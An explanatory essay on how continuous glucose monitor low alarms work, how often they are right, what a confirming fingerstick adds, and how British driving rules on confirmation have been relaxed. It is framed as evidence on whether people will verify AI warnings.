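# Glucose-monitor alarms, the confirming fingerstick, and whether people will verify AI warnings

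## How a glucose monitor warns of a low, and what a fingerstick adds

A continuous glucose monitor, or CGM, is a small sensor that people with diabetes wear on the arm or stomach. It estimates their glucose (blood sugar) every few minutes and can sound an alarm when the estimate falls too low. In a fingerstick, the older method, the person pricks a finger and tests a drop of blood with a strip and a separate meter. Many CGM wearers also keep a meter. Official rules have told them to confirm a sensor reading with a fingerstick before relying on it, although regulators have relaxed this requirement for many devices. Some rules for artificial intelligence now also rely on a person to check a machine's warning before acting on it. Glucose alarms have been in use for about twenty years, so there is evidence about how people use such a check.

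Hypoglycaemia, or a low, is a glucose level below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL), and doctors treat anything below 3.0 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) as clinically serious. *Patients' and caregivers' experiences of using continuous glucose monitoring*, an interview study, includes a mother's account of an alarm that went off at about 11 at night. The sensor showed her young son's glucose at 2.2 mmol/L (about 40 mg/dL). He had never had a low at that hour, and she had not planned to test him until midnight. She believed that by then he could have died or gone into a coma.

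Anyone who hears an alarm like that can treat the low at once, test first, or ignore it. Giving sugar immediately treats a low fastest, but if the sensor is wrong, it raises a normal glucose level and, at night, means waking a child unnecessarily. A fingerstick may expose a false alarm, but it briefly delays treatment. Ignoring the alarm does no harm if it is false but can be fatal if the low is real.

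### Why a person may not notice a low

Insulin moves glucose out of the blood and into the cells. A healthy pancreas releases less of it as glucose falls, but nobody can take back a dose they have already injected. In *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, Choudhary and Amiel (2018) point out that insulin given under the skin starts working slowly and lasts a long time, so people must estimate in advance how food, alcohol, exercise or illness will affect them. Someone impatient with a high reading may also inject twice in quick succession, so the doses overlap. Choudhary and Amiel report about 1.3 severe episodes of low glucose per person per year among adults with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. An episode is "severe" if somebody else has to help. Only 18 to 36% of people have one in a given year, but a small group has them very often.

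The early symptoms of a low are shaking, sweating and hunger. As glucose falls further, the brain runs short of fuel and thinking suffers, commonly at or below 55 mg/dL, according to *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance* (Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues, 2019). This is a problem for any rule that asks the wearer to verify an alarm, because the low impairs the judgement needed to verify it.

Some people get no early symptoms of a low. Repeated mild lows dull both the symptoms and the hormones that normally push glucose back up. This condition, called impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia, raises the risk of a severe low to three to six times the usual level, according to Choudhary and Amiel. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* (2026) gives an overall prevalence of 17.6%, with higher rates in type 1 than in type 2 diabetes. Even people without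 that diagnosis seem to miss many lows. *Time below range alone is insufficient to identify severe hypoglycaemia risk* (2025) cites a study in which participants noticed fewer than half of the lows that their sensors recorded. An unnoticed low on a sensor trace may be a real low that the wearer failed to feel or a sensor error, and the trace alone can't show which.

Sleep makes matters worse. In *Defective Awakening Response to Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Patients with Type 1 Diabetes*, Schultes, Jauch-Chara and colleagues (2007) studied 16 people with type 1 diabetes and 16 without it in a sleep laboratory. Once each person reached light sleep, the researchers infused insulin for an hour until glucose had dropped to 2.2 mmol/L, the figure the boy's sensor showed. As the title indicates, the people with diabetes had an impaired waking response. The commentary *Awakening from Sleep and Hypoglycemia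 in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* points out that glucose dropped too quickly for the experiment to determine the level at which a sleeper wakes. It also names audible alarms as a promising remedy.

The alarm may be the only warning for someone who is asleep or no longer feels lows. Choudhary and Amiel write of "technological awareness", which lasts only as long as the person wears the sensor. They also note that night alarms sometimes disturb the partner more than the wearer, who sleeps through them.

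### From sensor to alarm

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) measures glucose in interstitial fluid, the watery liquid between the bloodstream and the cells, rather than in blood. *How Do Glucose Monitors Measure Sugar Levels in the Blood?*, a guide from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, describes how it works. The sensor sits just beneath the skin, where an enzyme on its surface reacts with glucose and produces a small electrical signal that strengthens as glucose rises. The device converts the signal into a number, and a transmitter sends that number to a phone, a separate receiver or an insulin pump.

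Glucose reaches this fluid later than it reaches the blood. Choudhary and Amiel put the lag at 3 to 10 minutes, and longer when glucose is changing fast. During a steep fall the sensor may read 1 to 1.5 mmol/L too high, so the wearer sees a reassuring 4 or 4.5 mmol/L when blood glucose is already at 3.0 or below. After the person eats sugar, the screen should keep showing a low for some minutes after blood glucose has recovered.

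Pressure on the sensor can also cause errors at night. When a person sleeps on the sensor, glucose drops in the fluid around its tip, so the reading falls and the alarm sounds even though blood glucose is not low. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on children and teenagers, lists these "compression" lows among the frequent causes of nuisance alarms.

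The simplest alarm is a threshold alarm, which sounds when the glucose estimate falls below a number the wearer has chosen. A higher number gives earlier warning but brings more alarms. Krakauer, Travassos and colleagues (2025), in *Glucose alarms approach with flash glucose monitoring system*, suggest 70 to 80 mg/dL for most people and up to 90 for children under six and frail older people, who need more time to react. They estimate that at 70 most people can expect one or two low alarms a day, or several hundred a year.

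An alarm set at 80 can be accurate even when the user doesn't need sugar, because glucose may hover at 78 and rise again without treatment. Some alarms are meant to prevent a low and others require treatment, and Giza and colleagues see this difference as one reason users do fingersticks to find out which kind they have.

A predictive alarm sounds before glucose reaches the low threshold. On Dexcom's G6 monitor, an algorithm triggers an "Urgent Low Soon" alert when it predicts that the glucose estimate will reach 55 mg/dL or less within 20 minutes. The device then holds back its ordinary low alarm for half an hour so that the wearer doesn't get two alarms for the same event. Puhr and colleagues, who worked for Dexcom, followed 1,424 people for 30 days before and after they switched to the G6 from a model without the alert. Among those who kept their low-alarm threshold at 70 mg/dL, time below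 54 mg/dL fell from 1.0% to 0.6% of the day, or from roughly 14 minutes to 9. The result is encouraging but hardly decisive, because the study had no comparison group and the before and after readings came from different sensors. Some monitors also have a rate-of-change alarm, which sounds when glucose is rising or falling quickly.

### What a fingerstick measures, and how a low is treated

A fingerstick measures glucose directly in the blood, so it avoids the CGM's lag and isn't affected by someone lying on the sensor. If the CGM shows 40 mg/dL and the meter shows 110, the most likely explanation is a compressed or faulty sensor.

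But the meter has errors too. According to IEEE's reference page *Glucose Meter*, the international standard requires at least 95% of results to fall within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement for values below 100 mg/dL. If the laboratory value is exactly 70, a meter that meets the standard may show anything from 55 to 85, and up to one result in twenty may fall outside that range. A fingerstick can therefore expose a false alarm with some confidence when the sensor is far off, but if the sensor reads 66 and the meter 74, the meter's result is only weak evidence that the alarm was false.

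A fingerstick also measures glucose at only one moment. A reading of 75 looks the same whether glucose has been steady or was 110 fifteen minutes earlier, and the difference matters a great deal to someone about to go back to sleep. The CGM shows the trend. Because each instrument provides information the other lacks, it is a little misleading to think of the fingerstick as the truth and the sensor as a guess.

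For glucose of 70 mg/dL or below, the American Diabetes Association teaches the "15-15 rule", which is to eat 15 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate, wait 15 minutes, check again, and repeat if glucose is still low or the CGM does not show it rising. A person who cannot safely swallow needs a helper to give them glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

In practice, only a quarter of the participants in Müller and colleagues' 2025 study, *How do hypoglycaemias affect the everyday life of people with diabetes*, treated lows adequately. Giza and colleagues describe children and parents who, upset by an alert, gave too much carbohydrate, which raised glucose sharply afterwards. Treating at once carries little risk if it means taking 15 grams of sugar, but the risk grows if a frightened person eats much more than that.

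### Terms for the check and for skipping it

A *confirmation rule* is a requirement to check an automated warning against a second source before acting on it. Whether a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) needs such a rule depends on the use regulators have approved it for. *Adjunctive use* means that a fingerstick must confirm a CGM reading before treatment. *Non-adjunctive use* means that the wearer may make treatment decisions on the CGM reading alone. Williams, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Making sense of sensors*, an article for British diabetes nurses, distinguish the two by whether the wearer may dose insulin from the CGM reading. Insulin dosing matters because a wearer who trusts a false reading of 250 mg/dL may inject enough insulin to cause a real low, while one who trusts a false low only eats some sugar.

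The *positive predictive value* of a monitor's low alarms is the share that are true. If a wearer gets ten low alarms and seven of them signal real lows, the value is 70%.

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two responses to a warning device. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, for example by reaching for glucose tablets. *Reliance* is assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent. *Adolescents’ and their parents’ experiences of using a closed-loop system* reports that teenagers whose pumps adjusted insulin automatically from sensor readings went to bed confident that an alarm would wake them if they went low. One 14-year-old had slept through the first bleeps on a few nights and woken only when they grew louder. Requiring a fingerstick after each alarm protects against false alarms, so it affects compliance. It doesn't protect a sleeper whose sensor reads 4.5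 mmol/L while their blood glucose is 3.0, because no alarm has sounded to prompt a fingerstick.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without adequately weighing other evidence. A man shows this bias if he is shaking and sweating but decides he must be fine because his monitor reads 90 mg/dL. He also shows it if he feels well and has just had a normal fingerstick, but eats sugar because the alarm is still going.

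*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its known error rate warrants. Parents in the closed-loop study were glad to read their child's glucose off the handset at night instead of pricking the sleeping child's finger. Whether that counts as complacency depends on how often the handset is wrong and what a wrong reading would lead them to do. If the errors are rare and mostly harmless, the parents are sensible to skip the fingerstick. The term better fits a mother who knows that her son's sensor gives false lows whenever he rolls onto it, but still gives him juice at every alarm without testing.

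*Alarm fatigue* means responding to alarms more slowly, less often or not at all after many of them, especially false or unhelpful ones. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, surveyed 838 American adults with type 1 diabetes, and 258 of them (31%) said they often or always ignored alarms. The question covered every sort of alarm, including those for high glucose and technical faults, and only 18% of the people invited responded, so the figure is not a measure of how many people sleep through lows. One patient of Choudhary and Amiel's had impaired awareness, a history of repeated severe lows, and a pump that could cut off insulin automatically when the sensor read low. Frustrated by the alarms, she stopped using the sensor at night. Her fingersticks over the same period still showed night-time lows.

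### How a glucose alarm differs from an AI warning

How wearers treat the confirming fingerstick is some guide to whether people will verify AI warnings. The wearer is in some ways the ideal checker, because their own health is at stake, the test is quick, and the result is a number. If wearers often skip the check, it would be optimistic to expect more diligence from an employee reviewing the hundredth software alert of the day on someone else's behalf. But this inference holds only if the wearers were wrong to skip it, and sometimes they are right. A person who is plainly going low may do better to eat first and test afterwards.

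Most CGM alarms go off when the device's glucose estimate crosses a chosen cut-off, and a fingerstick can measure nearly the same quantity a moment later. An AI flag is often a judgement, for instance that a scan looks suspicious or that a patient is likely to deteriorate. Such a judgement has no equivalent of the fingerstick, so whoever verifies it must gather other evidence and form their own judgement, which takes longer and may also be mistaken.

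The predictive glucose alarm falls somewhere in between. When the device forecasts 55 mg/dL within 20 minutes, a fingerstick of 85 now does not refute it, because glucose may still be falling. If the wearer eats something, as the alarm is meant to prompt, the low may never arrive, and they will not find out whether it would have arrived without the food. A hospital that treats a patient early because software predicted a decline has the same difficulty learning whether the software was right.

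## How often a low alarm is right, and when a check is worth making

Whether a fingerstick is worth doing depends largely on how often the alarm is wrong, and published figures differ widely. Barely half of the low alerts at 70 mg/dL were true in a Korean test of one sensor, compared with almost nine in ten in an American test of another. Much of that gap probably has little to do with sensor quality.

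### Where the errors come from

Sensor readings lag behind blood glucose because glucose takes time to diffuse into the tissue fluid and the instrument adds its own delay, according to *A Comparison of Time Delay in Three Continuous Glucose Monitors* (Sinha, McKeon and colleagues, 2017). The total delay averaged 3.5 minutes for Dexcom's G7 sensor in the American test (Garg, Kipnes and colleagues, 2022, *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Adults*). It averaged 5.2 minutes for the CareSens Air in the Korean one (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*).

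If glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute and the sensor lags by five minutes, the sensor shows 75 when blood glucose is already 60, so an alarm set at 70 does not sound.

In *Accuracy and reliability of a continuous glucose monitoring system*, Van Baal, Raess and colleagues (2025) measured how the error grows as glucose falls faster. They fitted Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 to 92 people who had lows in a German university hospital. Most of them were having an insulin tolerance test, in which doctors inject insulin into a vein to push glucose below 40 mg/dL and see how the body's hormones respond. During lows, 16.2% of sensor readings differed from the hospital's bedside meter by more than 20 mg/dL when glucose was steady or rising slightly, compared with 41.7% when it was falling by more than 1 mg/dL a minute. The sensor read higher than the blood for most of the first hour and then caught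 up.

Delay doesn't seem to explain all of this, because comparing each blood sample with the sensor reading from 15 minutes later barely reduced the error. Injecting insulin into a vein is also a harsher test than anything a wearer would experience at home. Among the 13 people in the study who had diabetes and injected insulin under the skin as usual, 81.5% of the 65 sensor readings during lows were within 20 mg/dL of the meter. But only six of those readings came from lows below 54 mg/dL, and three of the six were off by more than 20 mg/dL.

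Sensor lag hides lows while glucose is falling, and pressure on the sensor during sleep creates false ones. Medicines can also distort readings. Van Baal and colleagues checked for high doses of paracetamol (acetaminophen), aspirin and vitamin C, and for the antibiotic tetracycline. The limits depend on the device. In AACE's *CGM Device Comparison*, a chart from an American association of endocrinologists, the vitamin C warning applies above 500 mg a day for the FreeStyle Libre 2 and above 1,000 mg a day for the Libre 2 Plus. Vitamin C tends to raise readings on Abbott's sensors, so it is more likely to hide a low than to set off a false low alarm. Garg and colleagues report that neither vitamin C nor paracetamol affects the G7.

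Some sensors are faulty. *The Role of Remote Glucose Management Using Real-time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, a review of sensor use in intensive care, describes a Dexcom G6 that showed 40 to 55 mg/dL for three and a half hours when glucose was not low. Staff recalibrated it several times and then replaced it. A fault can also affect many sensors at once, as some Abbott users found in 2025. In the G7 study, 40 of the 670 sensors that participants tried to start never gave a reading. New sensors are also less accurate. On the first day, 87.4% of readings from G7 sensors on the arm were close to the laboratory value, compared with 97.2% on the fourth.

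The software that converts the sensor's electrical signal into a glucose reading also affects how often that reading is low. In *Glucose values from the same continuous glucose monitoring sensor significantly differ*, 13 patients each had one Libre sensor read by two generations of Abbott's algorithm. The two sets of readings differed by only 5.9 mg/dL on average, but from the same sensor data, the older algorithm put the patients below range 6.5% of the time and the newer one 3.5%.

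### Why average error says little about alarms

Manufacturers usually summarise accuracy with the *mean absolute relative difference*, or MARD. Researchers calculate it by pairing each sensor reading with a blood measurement, expressing the difference as a percentage of the blood value, ignoring its sign, and averaging the results. If blood glucose is 100 mg/dL and the sensor shows 92 or 108, the error is 8%. Williams and colleagues report that a MARD under 10% is the usual standard for dosing insulin, but they warn that the average can hide serious errors at very low or very high glucose.

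For alarms, it is crucial whether the sensor reads too high or too low. Suppose the blood is at 75 mg/dL and the alarm is set at 70. A reading of 65 sets off a false alarm and a reading of 85 doesn't, although both are 13% off. If the blood is at 65, a reading that is 10 too high misses the low. MARD also gives little weight to lows, since people spend most of their time at higher levels. In the CareSens Air study, fewer than 2% of the paired readings came from blood below 70 mg/dL, so the sensor could have been very poor at detecting lows without much effect on its MARD.

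Two other measures count how many readings are close enough to be useful. A reading meets the *20/20* standard if it is within 20 mg/dL of the blood value when glucose is below about 100 mg/dL (5.5 mmol/L), or within 20% when glucose is higher. The *40/40* standard uses 40 instead of 20, and a reading that fails it is far enough off to cause a dangerous insulin dose. For the CareSens Air, 89.0% of all readings met the 20/20 standard and 98.9% met the 40/40. When blood glucose was between 54 and 69 mg/dL, only 77.6% met the 20/20.

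These measures are more useful than MARD, but a reading can pass 20/20 and still set off a false alarm. If the sensor shows 62 when blood glucose is 80, the reading passes even though the person isn't low. To know how much to trust an alarm, a wearer needs its positive predictive value, which device studies usually call the *true alert rate*. To know how often the sensor misses lows, the wearer needs the *detection rate*, the share of real lows for which the sensor also read low.

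### The CareSens Air figures

Kim and colleagues tested the CareSens Air at four South Korean sites on adults, three-quarters of whom had type 1 diabetes. The 83 people in the analysis each wore a sensor for 15 days and came in for four eight-hour sessions, during which staff drew blood from a vein about every 15 minutes and measured its glucose on a laboratory analyser. Participants ate normally and chose their own insulin doses, and the researchers did not induce any lows. The researchers then worked out when the sensor would have sounded a low alarm, and counted the alarm as true if a blood sample within 15 minutes was also below the threshold.

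At 70 mg/dL, 92 of 167 alerts (55.1%) were true, compared with only 5 of 42 (11.9%) at 54 mg/dL. The sensor also missed many lows, detecting 111 of the 169 below 70 (65.7%) and 7 of the 17 below 54. Widening the window to 30 minutes raised the number of true alerts at 70 only from 92 to 94, so slight mistiming doesn't explain the remaining false alerts.

Yet the sensor's MARD was 10.4%, close to the usual standard. It gave so many false low alerts because real lows were rare. Blood glucose was below 70 in only 169 of 10,029 paired readings. The sensor gave 75 false alerts in the nearly 9,900 readings when the person was not low, an error rate of less than 1%, but that was still almost as many false alerts as true ones. High glucose was much more common in the same sessions, and 88.3% of the sensor's high alerts were true.

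The figure for 54 mg/dL needs more caution. It rests on only 42 alerts, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 25%. The definition of a false alert is also strict. If the sensor shows 53 and blood glucose is 60, the alert counts as false, although the person is low and should probably take sugar. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the 37 false alerts were of this kind. With the G7 worn on the arm and its alarm set at 55 mg/dL, only 51.0% of alerts came with blood glucose below 55, but 91.3% came with it below 70, so most of its false alerts were of this kind.

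### Dexcom and Abbott sensors, in the clinic and at home

Garg and colleagues, some of whom worked for Dexcom, tested the G7 on 316 adults at 12 American sites. Unlike the Korean team, they deliberately caused high and low glucose by changing the timing and amount of food and insulin. The closest comparison for Abbott is an earlier study of the FreeStyle Libre 2, which also manipulated glucose. *Non-invasive and minimally invasive glucose monitoring devices* (Lindner, Kuwabara and Holt, 2021) reports that study's alarm figures.

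| Sensor | Alarm threshold | True alerts | Lows detected | Did researchers induce lows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareSens Air | 54 mg/dL | 11.9% | 41.2% | No |
| CareSens Air | 70 mg/dL | 55.1% | 65.7% | No |
| Dexcom G7, on the arm | 55 mg/dL | 51.0% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Dexcom G7, on the arm | 70 mg/dL | 86.9% | 88.8% | Yes |
| FreeStyle Libre 2, adults | 70 mg/dL | 86% | 89.3% | Yes |

The Dexcom and Abbott sensors perform almost equally well at 70 mg/dL. For Abbott's newer Libre 3, *Blood glucose monitoring devices for type 1 diabetes* gives a MARD of 7.8% and a 20/20 rate of 93.4% in a study of 108 people that did not manipulate glucose. ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators, lists a MARD of 8.9% for adults when researchers did manipulate it, compared with 8.2% for the G7. The Libre 3 was least reliable below 54 mg/dL. *An updated algorithm for an effective choice of continuous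 glucose monitoring* reports that 80.0% of the sensor's readings in that range were acceptably close, compared with 95.2% at 54 to 69 mg/dL.

Direct comparisons haven't settled whether the Libre 3 or the G7 is more accurate. Abbott promotes a study of 55 adults who wore both sensors at once, in which the Libre 3 was more accurate. Diabettech's *It’s ATTD again, and here’s another CGM accuracy study…* describes a later German comparison of 24 adults, in which the two were about equal against the standard laboratory analyser and both tended to read too high. A sensor that reads high gives fewer false low alarms but misses more real lows.

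In a smaller test, Garg and colleagues studied Dexcom's predictive alarm, which warns that glucose will reach 55 mg/dL within 20 minutes. Of the 17 alerts from sensors on the arm, 8 preceded blood glucose of 55 or below within half an hour, and 16 preceded 70 or below. Of the 27 from sensors on the abdomen, 11 preceded 55 or below and 18 preceded 70 or below. The alarm is therefore much better evidence that glucose will fall to 70 or below than that it will reach the more serious low of 55.

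None of these percentages is a safe estimate of how often an alarm is right at home, mainly because that depends on how often the wearer goes low. Garg and colleagues induced lows, so roughly 14% of the blood samples they paired with arm sensors were below 70 mg/dL, against 1.7% in the Korean study. If 14% of readings are low, a hypothetical sensor that catches 89% of lows and wrongly flags 1% of other readings would be right in about 94% of its alerts. The same sensor would be right in 76% of alerts if 3.5% of readings were low, the newer algorithm's figure for the 13 Libre users, and in 61% if 1.7% were low. Someone who rarely goes low should therefore expect a larger share of false alarms than someone who goes low every day.

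The studies also seem to have counted low readings rather than separate episodes. A long, deep low produces many readings that are easy to get right. But the wearer usually hears the alarm as glucose crosses the threshold, when a small error is enough to make the alarm false.

Clinic sessions are also easier on sensors than daily life is. Pemberton, Andrews and colleagues, in *International clinical opinion on transparency, standardisation, and calibration alignment* (2026), point out that glucose changed by about 0.8 mg/dL a minute in most manufacturers' main trials, while a realistic meal and insulin dose produce changes of 1.0 to 1.2. People giving blood every 15 minutes also have little chance to fall asleep on the sensor. Garg and colleagues excluded sensors that failed before a participant's first session, but people wearing sensors at home experience those failures.

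For the Libre 3, the glucose values used to test accuracy may differ from those the wearer sees. Diabettech argues that the recorded values, which researchers compare with blood, are smoothed afterwards, making the sensor look more accurate than it is. The alarm has to work in real time, without later readings. *Discrepancies between current displayed and auto-logged glucose values in FreeStyle Libre 3* (Witthauer, Mendez and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the displayed and recorded values are not always the same.

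*Performance of a New Continuous Glucose Monitoring System in German Adults* (Jendrike, Link and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinese-made Sinocare i3 performed about as well as established sensors at a German study centre. But *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* reports that in a home study of 36 people, the i3 had a MARD of 17.2% and only 77.1% of the sensors survived. The home study compared the sensor with fingersticks, so some of the measured error comes from the meter. Accuracy doesn't always drop at home. In *Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a study of 12 people, the Libre 2 had a MARD of 16.3% at home, but the Dexcom G6 had one of 10.2%. Neither home study gives an alarm rate.

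The choice of blood sample also affects the results. Fingertip and vein glucose differ by about 10% on average in people with type 1 diabetes, and by as much as 30% after a meal, according to Pemberton and colleagues. Lindner and colleagues pooled 15 studies, mostly of older devices, and found that the devices detected 82% of lows in studies that tested blood from a vein and 53% in those that used fingersticks.

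A new guideline from an international working group should make sensors easier to compare. *Clinical assessment and acceptance criteria for continuous glucose monitoring (CGM) system performance* (Pleus, Eichenlaub and colleagues, 2026) sets out common test procedures and minimum accuracy. The tests require faster glucose changes, fingertip blood, and a minimum share of readings in the low range. This minimum gives researchers enough lows to study, but it also means the tests will still contain more lows than many people have at home.

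### What a fingerstick adds to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is true after a fingerstick, based on the chance beforehand and how often the meter is right. Take the Korean figure of 55% for an alarm at 70 mg/dL, and suppose, for illustration, that the meter is right 95% of the time whether or not the person is low.

Out of 2,000 such alarms, 1,100 are true and 900 are false. The meter shows a low in 1,045 of the true cases and, by mistake, in 45 of the false ones. So of the 1,090 people who get a low result, 1,045 really are low, or about 96%. The meter gives a normal result to 855 of the people who aren't low and to 55 who are. Of those 910 people, about 6% are low despite the result. In symbols, with *p* for the chance beforehand:

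- Chance of a low after a low result = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))
- Chance of a low after a normal result = 0.05*p* / (0.05*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*))

The value of a fingerstick depends on how likely the alarm was to be right before the check. If 12% of alarms at 54 mg/dL are right, a low result from an equally good meter raises the chance that glucose is really low to only 72%, while a normal result cuts it to less than 1%. In that case, the fingerstick is much better at ruling out a low than at confirming one.

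Close to the threshold, the meter will be right less than 95% of the time. If it were right only 70% of the time, a normal result after an alarm with a 55% chance of being right would still leave about a one in three chance of a low, so the result would be a poor reason to go back to sleep.

Sugar on the finger is another common source of error. Someone who has just peeled an orange or handled a glucose tablet may get a normal or high reading while their blood glucose is low, which is dangerous because they may then dismiss a true alarm. Washing and drying the hands before the test prevents this, and is especially important for someone who eats just before testing. A surprising result is a good reason to wash and test again.

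When glucose is changing quickly, a disagreement between the sensor and a fingerstick is hard to interpret. Under a Barcelona hospital's protocol for using the G7 in intensive care, *Clinical trial protocol for continuous glucose monitoring in critical care*, staff are not to compare the two at such times. If the sensor shows 68 and rising and the meter shows 85, they may both be right, because the sensor reading reflects blood glucose from a few minutes earlier.

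### When to check, treat or ignore

Even an excellent test isn't always worth doing first. The choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, and let:

- *F* be the cost of treating a false low, such as unneeded sugar or waking a child
- *M* be the cost of ignoring a true low
- *k* be the cost of the test itself, in effort, money and discomfort
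- *D* be the cost of delaying treatment of a true low while testing

Assume for the moment that the fingerstick is never wrong. Someone who treats at once pays *F* whenever the alarm is false, so their average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Someone who ignores the alarm pays *M* whenever it is true, for an average of *pM*. Someone who checks always pays *k*, and also pays *D* if the alarm turns out to be true, for an average of *k* + *pD*. Checking is therefore better than treating at once when

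(1 − *p*)*F* > *k* + *pD*,

and better than ignoring the alarm when

*pM* > *k* + *pD*.

To see how this works, set *D* at 1 and measure everything else against it. Say that treating a false low costs 2, ignoring a true one costs 20, and a test costs 0.5. These costs are illustrative, and no study has measured them on a common scale. The average costs are then:

| Chance the alarm is true | Treat at once | Check first | Ignore |
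|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 0.51 | **0.20** |
| 12% | 1.76 | **0.62** | 2.40 |
| 55% | **0.90** | 1.05 | 11.00 |
| 87% | **0.26** | 1.37 | 17.40 |

Under these assumptions, checking is best when the chance of a true alarm is between about 3% and 50%. Below that range, true alarms are too rare to justify even a fingerstick. Above it, the wearer will usually need sugar anyway, and the test mostly delays it. By this reckoning, it is sensible for a CareSens Air wearer to treat every 70 mg/dL alarm without a fingerstick, and the case is even stronger for a G7 wearer.

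The result at 55% is close, however. If the harm of treating a false low is set at 4 instead of 2, treating at once has an average harm of 1.80 and checking is better. That might apply to a parent who tends to give far too much juice in a panic, or to someone who has gained weight from eating at every alarm. Repeated false treatment may also make the wearer take later alarms less seriously, as people do in laboratory experiments with unreliable warnings. On the other hand, delay is more harmful for someone who is alone and already confused. If the meter is downstairs at 3 a.m., the test may be more trouble than eating the sugar, and then checking can't be better than treating at any value of *p*.

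The 12% row probably makes checking look better than it is. It counts every alarm as false when blood glucose is 54 mg/dL or higher, even if the person is at 60 and would benefit from sugar. For this decision, *p* should be the chance that the person needs treatment, which is higher than the chance that their glucose is below 54. If even half of the "false" alarms were milder lows that needed sugar, *p* would be 56% and treating at once would be the better choice.

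Meter errors also make checking less attractive. If the meter is right 95% of the time and a person who gets a normal result does nothing more, the average loss from checking rises from 1.05 to about 1.62 when 55% of alarms are right. This is mainly because a false normal result leaves a real low untreated. When 12% of alarms are right, the loss rises from 0.62 to 0.82, and checking still has the lowest average loss of the options. These losses would be smaller if the sensor kept sounding and prompted the person to look again.

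A published alert rate is only a starting point for estimating *p*, because the wearer usually has other evidence. Shaking, a steep downward arrow or a recent large dose of insulin makes a true low more likely, and waking up lying on the sensor makes it less likely. The same person can therefore reasonably eat at once after one alarm and check with a meter first after another.

### What makes the fingerstick a good check

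The fingerstick is an unusually good check, partly because it takes only one strip and a small prick, which keeps *k* low. With the meter at hand, it also gives a result within a minute or so, and a real low gets little worse in that time.

A fingerstick result leaves little doubt about whether glucose is low, except when the reading is near the threshold or glucose is falling fast. In those cases, the person may need to test again or take sugar anyway.

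Finally, the meter's errors are largely independent of the sensor's, because the meter is a separate device testing a separate sample. Rechecking the sensor's display a minute later would be even cheaper and quicker, but it would repeat whatever error set off the alarm. Bayes' rule gives the 96% and 6% above only if the meter is no more likely to be wrong when the sensor is wrong.

That independence is weaker for sensors that need calibration. Users of the CareSens Air calibrate it with a fingerstick once a day, so an error in the meter reading can carry over into the sensor's later readings. If a tub of strips reads 20 mg/dL too low, calibrating with one can make the sensor read low too. When the sensor then sounds a false alarm, another strip from the same tub may appear to confirm it.

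## What the confirmation rules require, and how they have been relaxed

By the arithmetic above, a fingerstick is worth doing after some alarms but not others. An official rule can't be that flexible, because people have to remember and follow it while they feel ill. The strictest rules require a fingerstick whenever the sensor reads low. Others require one only when the reading and the person's symptoms disagree, such as when someone is shaking and sweating but the sensor reads 6.5 mmol/L. The mildest only require the wearer to carry a meter in case the sensor stops working.

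These rules guard against different errors. Testing after every low reading exposes false alarms but not missed lows, and for many wearers it would mean several hundred extra fingersticks a year. Testing when symptoms disagree with the reading can reveal a missed low, but only if the person feels it, so it does little for someone who is asleep or has impaired awareness of lows. Keeping a meter in the car does not protect against a sensor that is giving wrong readings unless something prompts the driver to use the meter.

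### The British driving rule

Drivers in Britain who take insulin must check their glucose before a journey and at least every two hours during it. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) accepted only fingersticks until 2019, when it began to accept sensor readings from car drivers and motorcyclists. Under the rules in DVLA's *New guidelines will make testing requirements simpler for drivers*, these drivers still had to do a fingerstick if the sensor showed 4.0 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) or below, if they had symptoms of low glucose, or if the reading didn't fit their symptoms. Bus and lorry drivers still had to use fingersticks for every check.

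That rule applied to car drivers for about six years. On 7 November 2025, DVLA rewrote its guidance for medical professionals, *Diabetes mellitus* (2025), and deleted the requirements to confirm readings of 4.0 or below and to test whenever symptoms appear. DVLA now requires sensor users to carry a back-up meter in case the sensor stops working or its readings don't match how the driver feels.

The leaflet for car drivers changed too. DVLA's *A guide to insulin treated diabetes and driving* (October 2025) asks drivers to confirm with a fingerstick if the sensor isn't working or if its reading "doesn't match how you feel". Bus and lorry drivers may now use sensors as well, and DVLA's *A guide for drivers with insulin treated diabetes* (2025) gives them almost the same instruction.

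| What the driver notices | Car drivers from 2019 | All drivers since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 3.8 mmol/L, driver feels well | Fingerstick required | Required only if feeling well counts as a mismatch |
| Sensor reads 3.4, driver is sweating | Fingerstick required | Not required |
| Sensor reads 6.5, driver is shaking | Fingerstick required | Fingerstick required |
| Sensor has stopped working | Fingerstick needed for the two-hourly check | Fingerstick required |

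The top row is ambiguous under the new wording. Many people feel nothing at 3.8, so a driver who feels well has no strong reason to think the sensor is wrong. A cautious driver might test anyway, which the leaflet would support but not require.

Many car drivers may not know that their rule has changed. The agency's note on the revision mentions only the change in the law for bus and lorry drivers. MyDiabetes, a diabetes website for Manchester, also said the November update "specifically affects" those drivers, and it kept the older wording for car drivers below that notice.

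The change probably doesn't make the roads much more dangerous. A false low reading is a nuisance to the driver but harmless to everyone else, since a driver who believes it will stop and eat. Other road users are in danger when the sensor misses a low, and a fingerstick after low readings never protected them from that. DVLA has kept the test that could protect them, the fingerstick for a driver who feels low while the sensor shows a normal reading.

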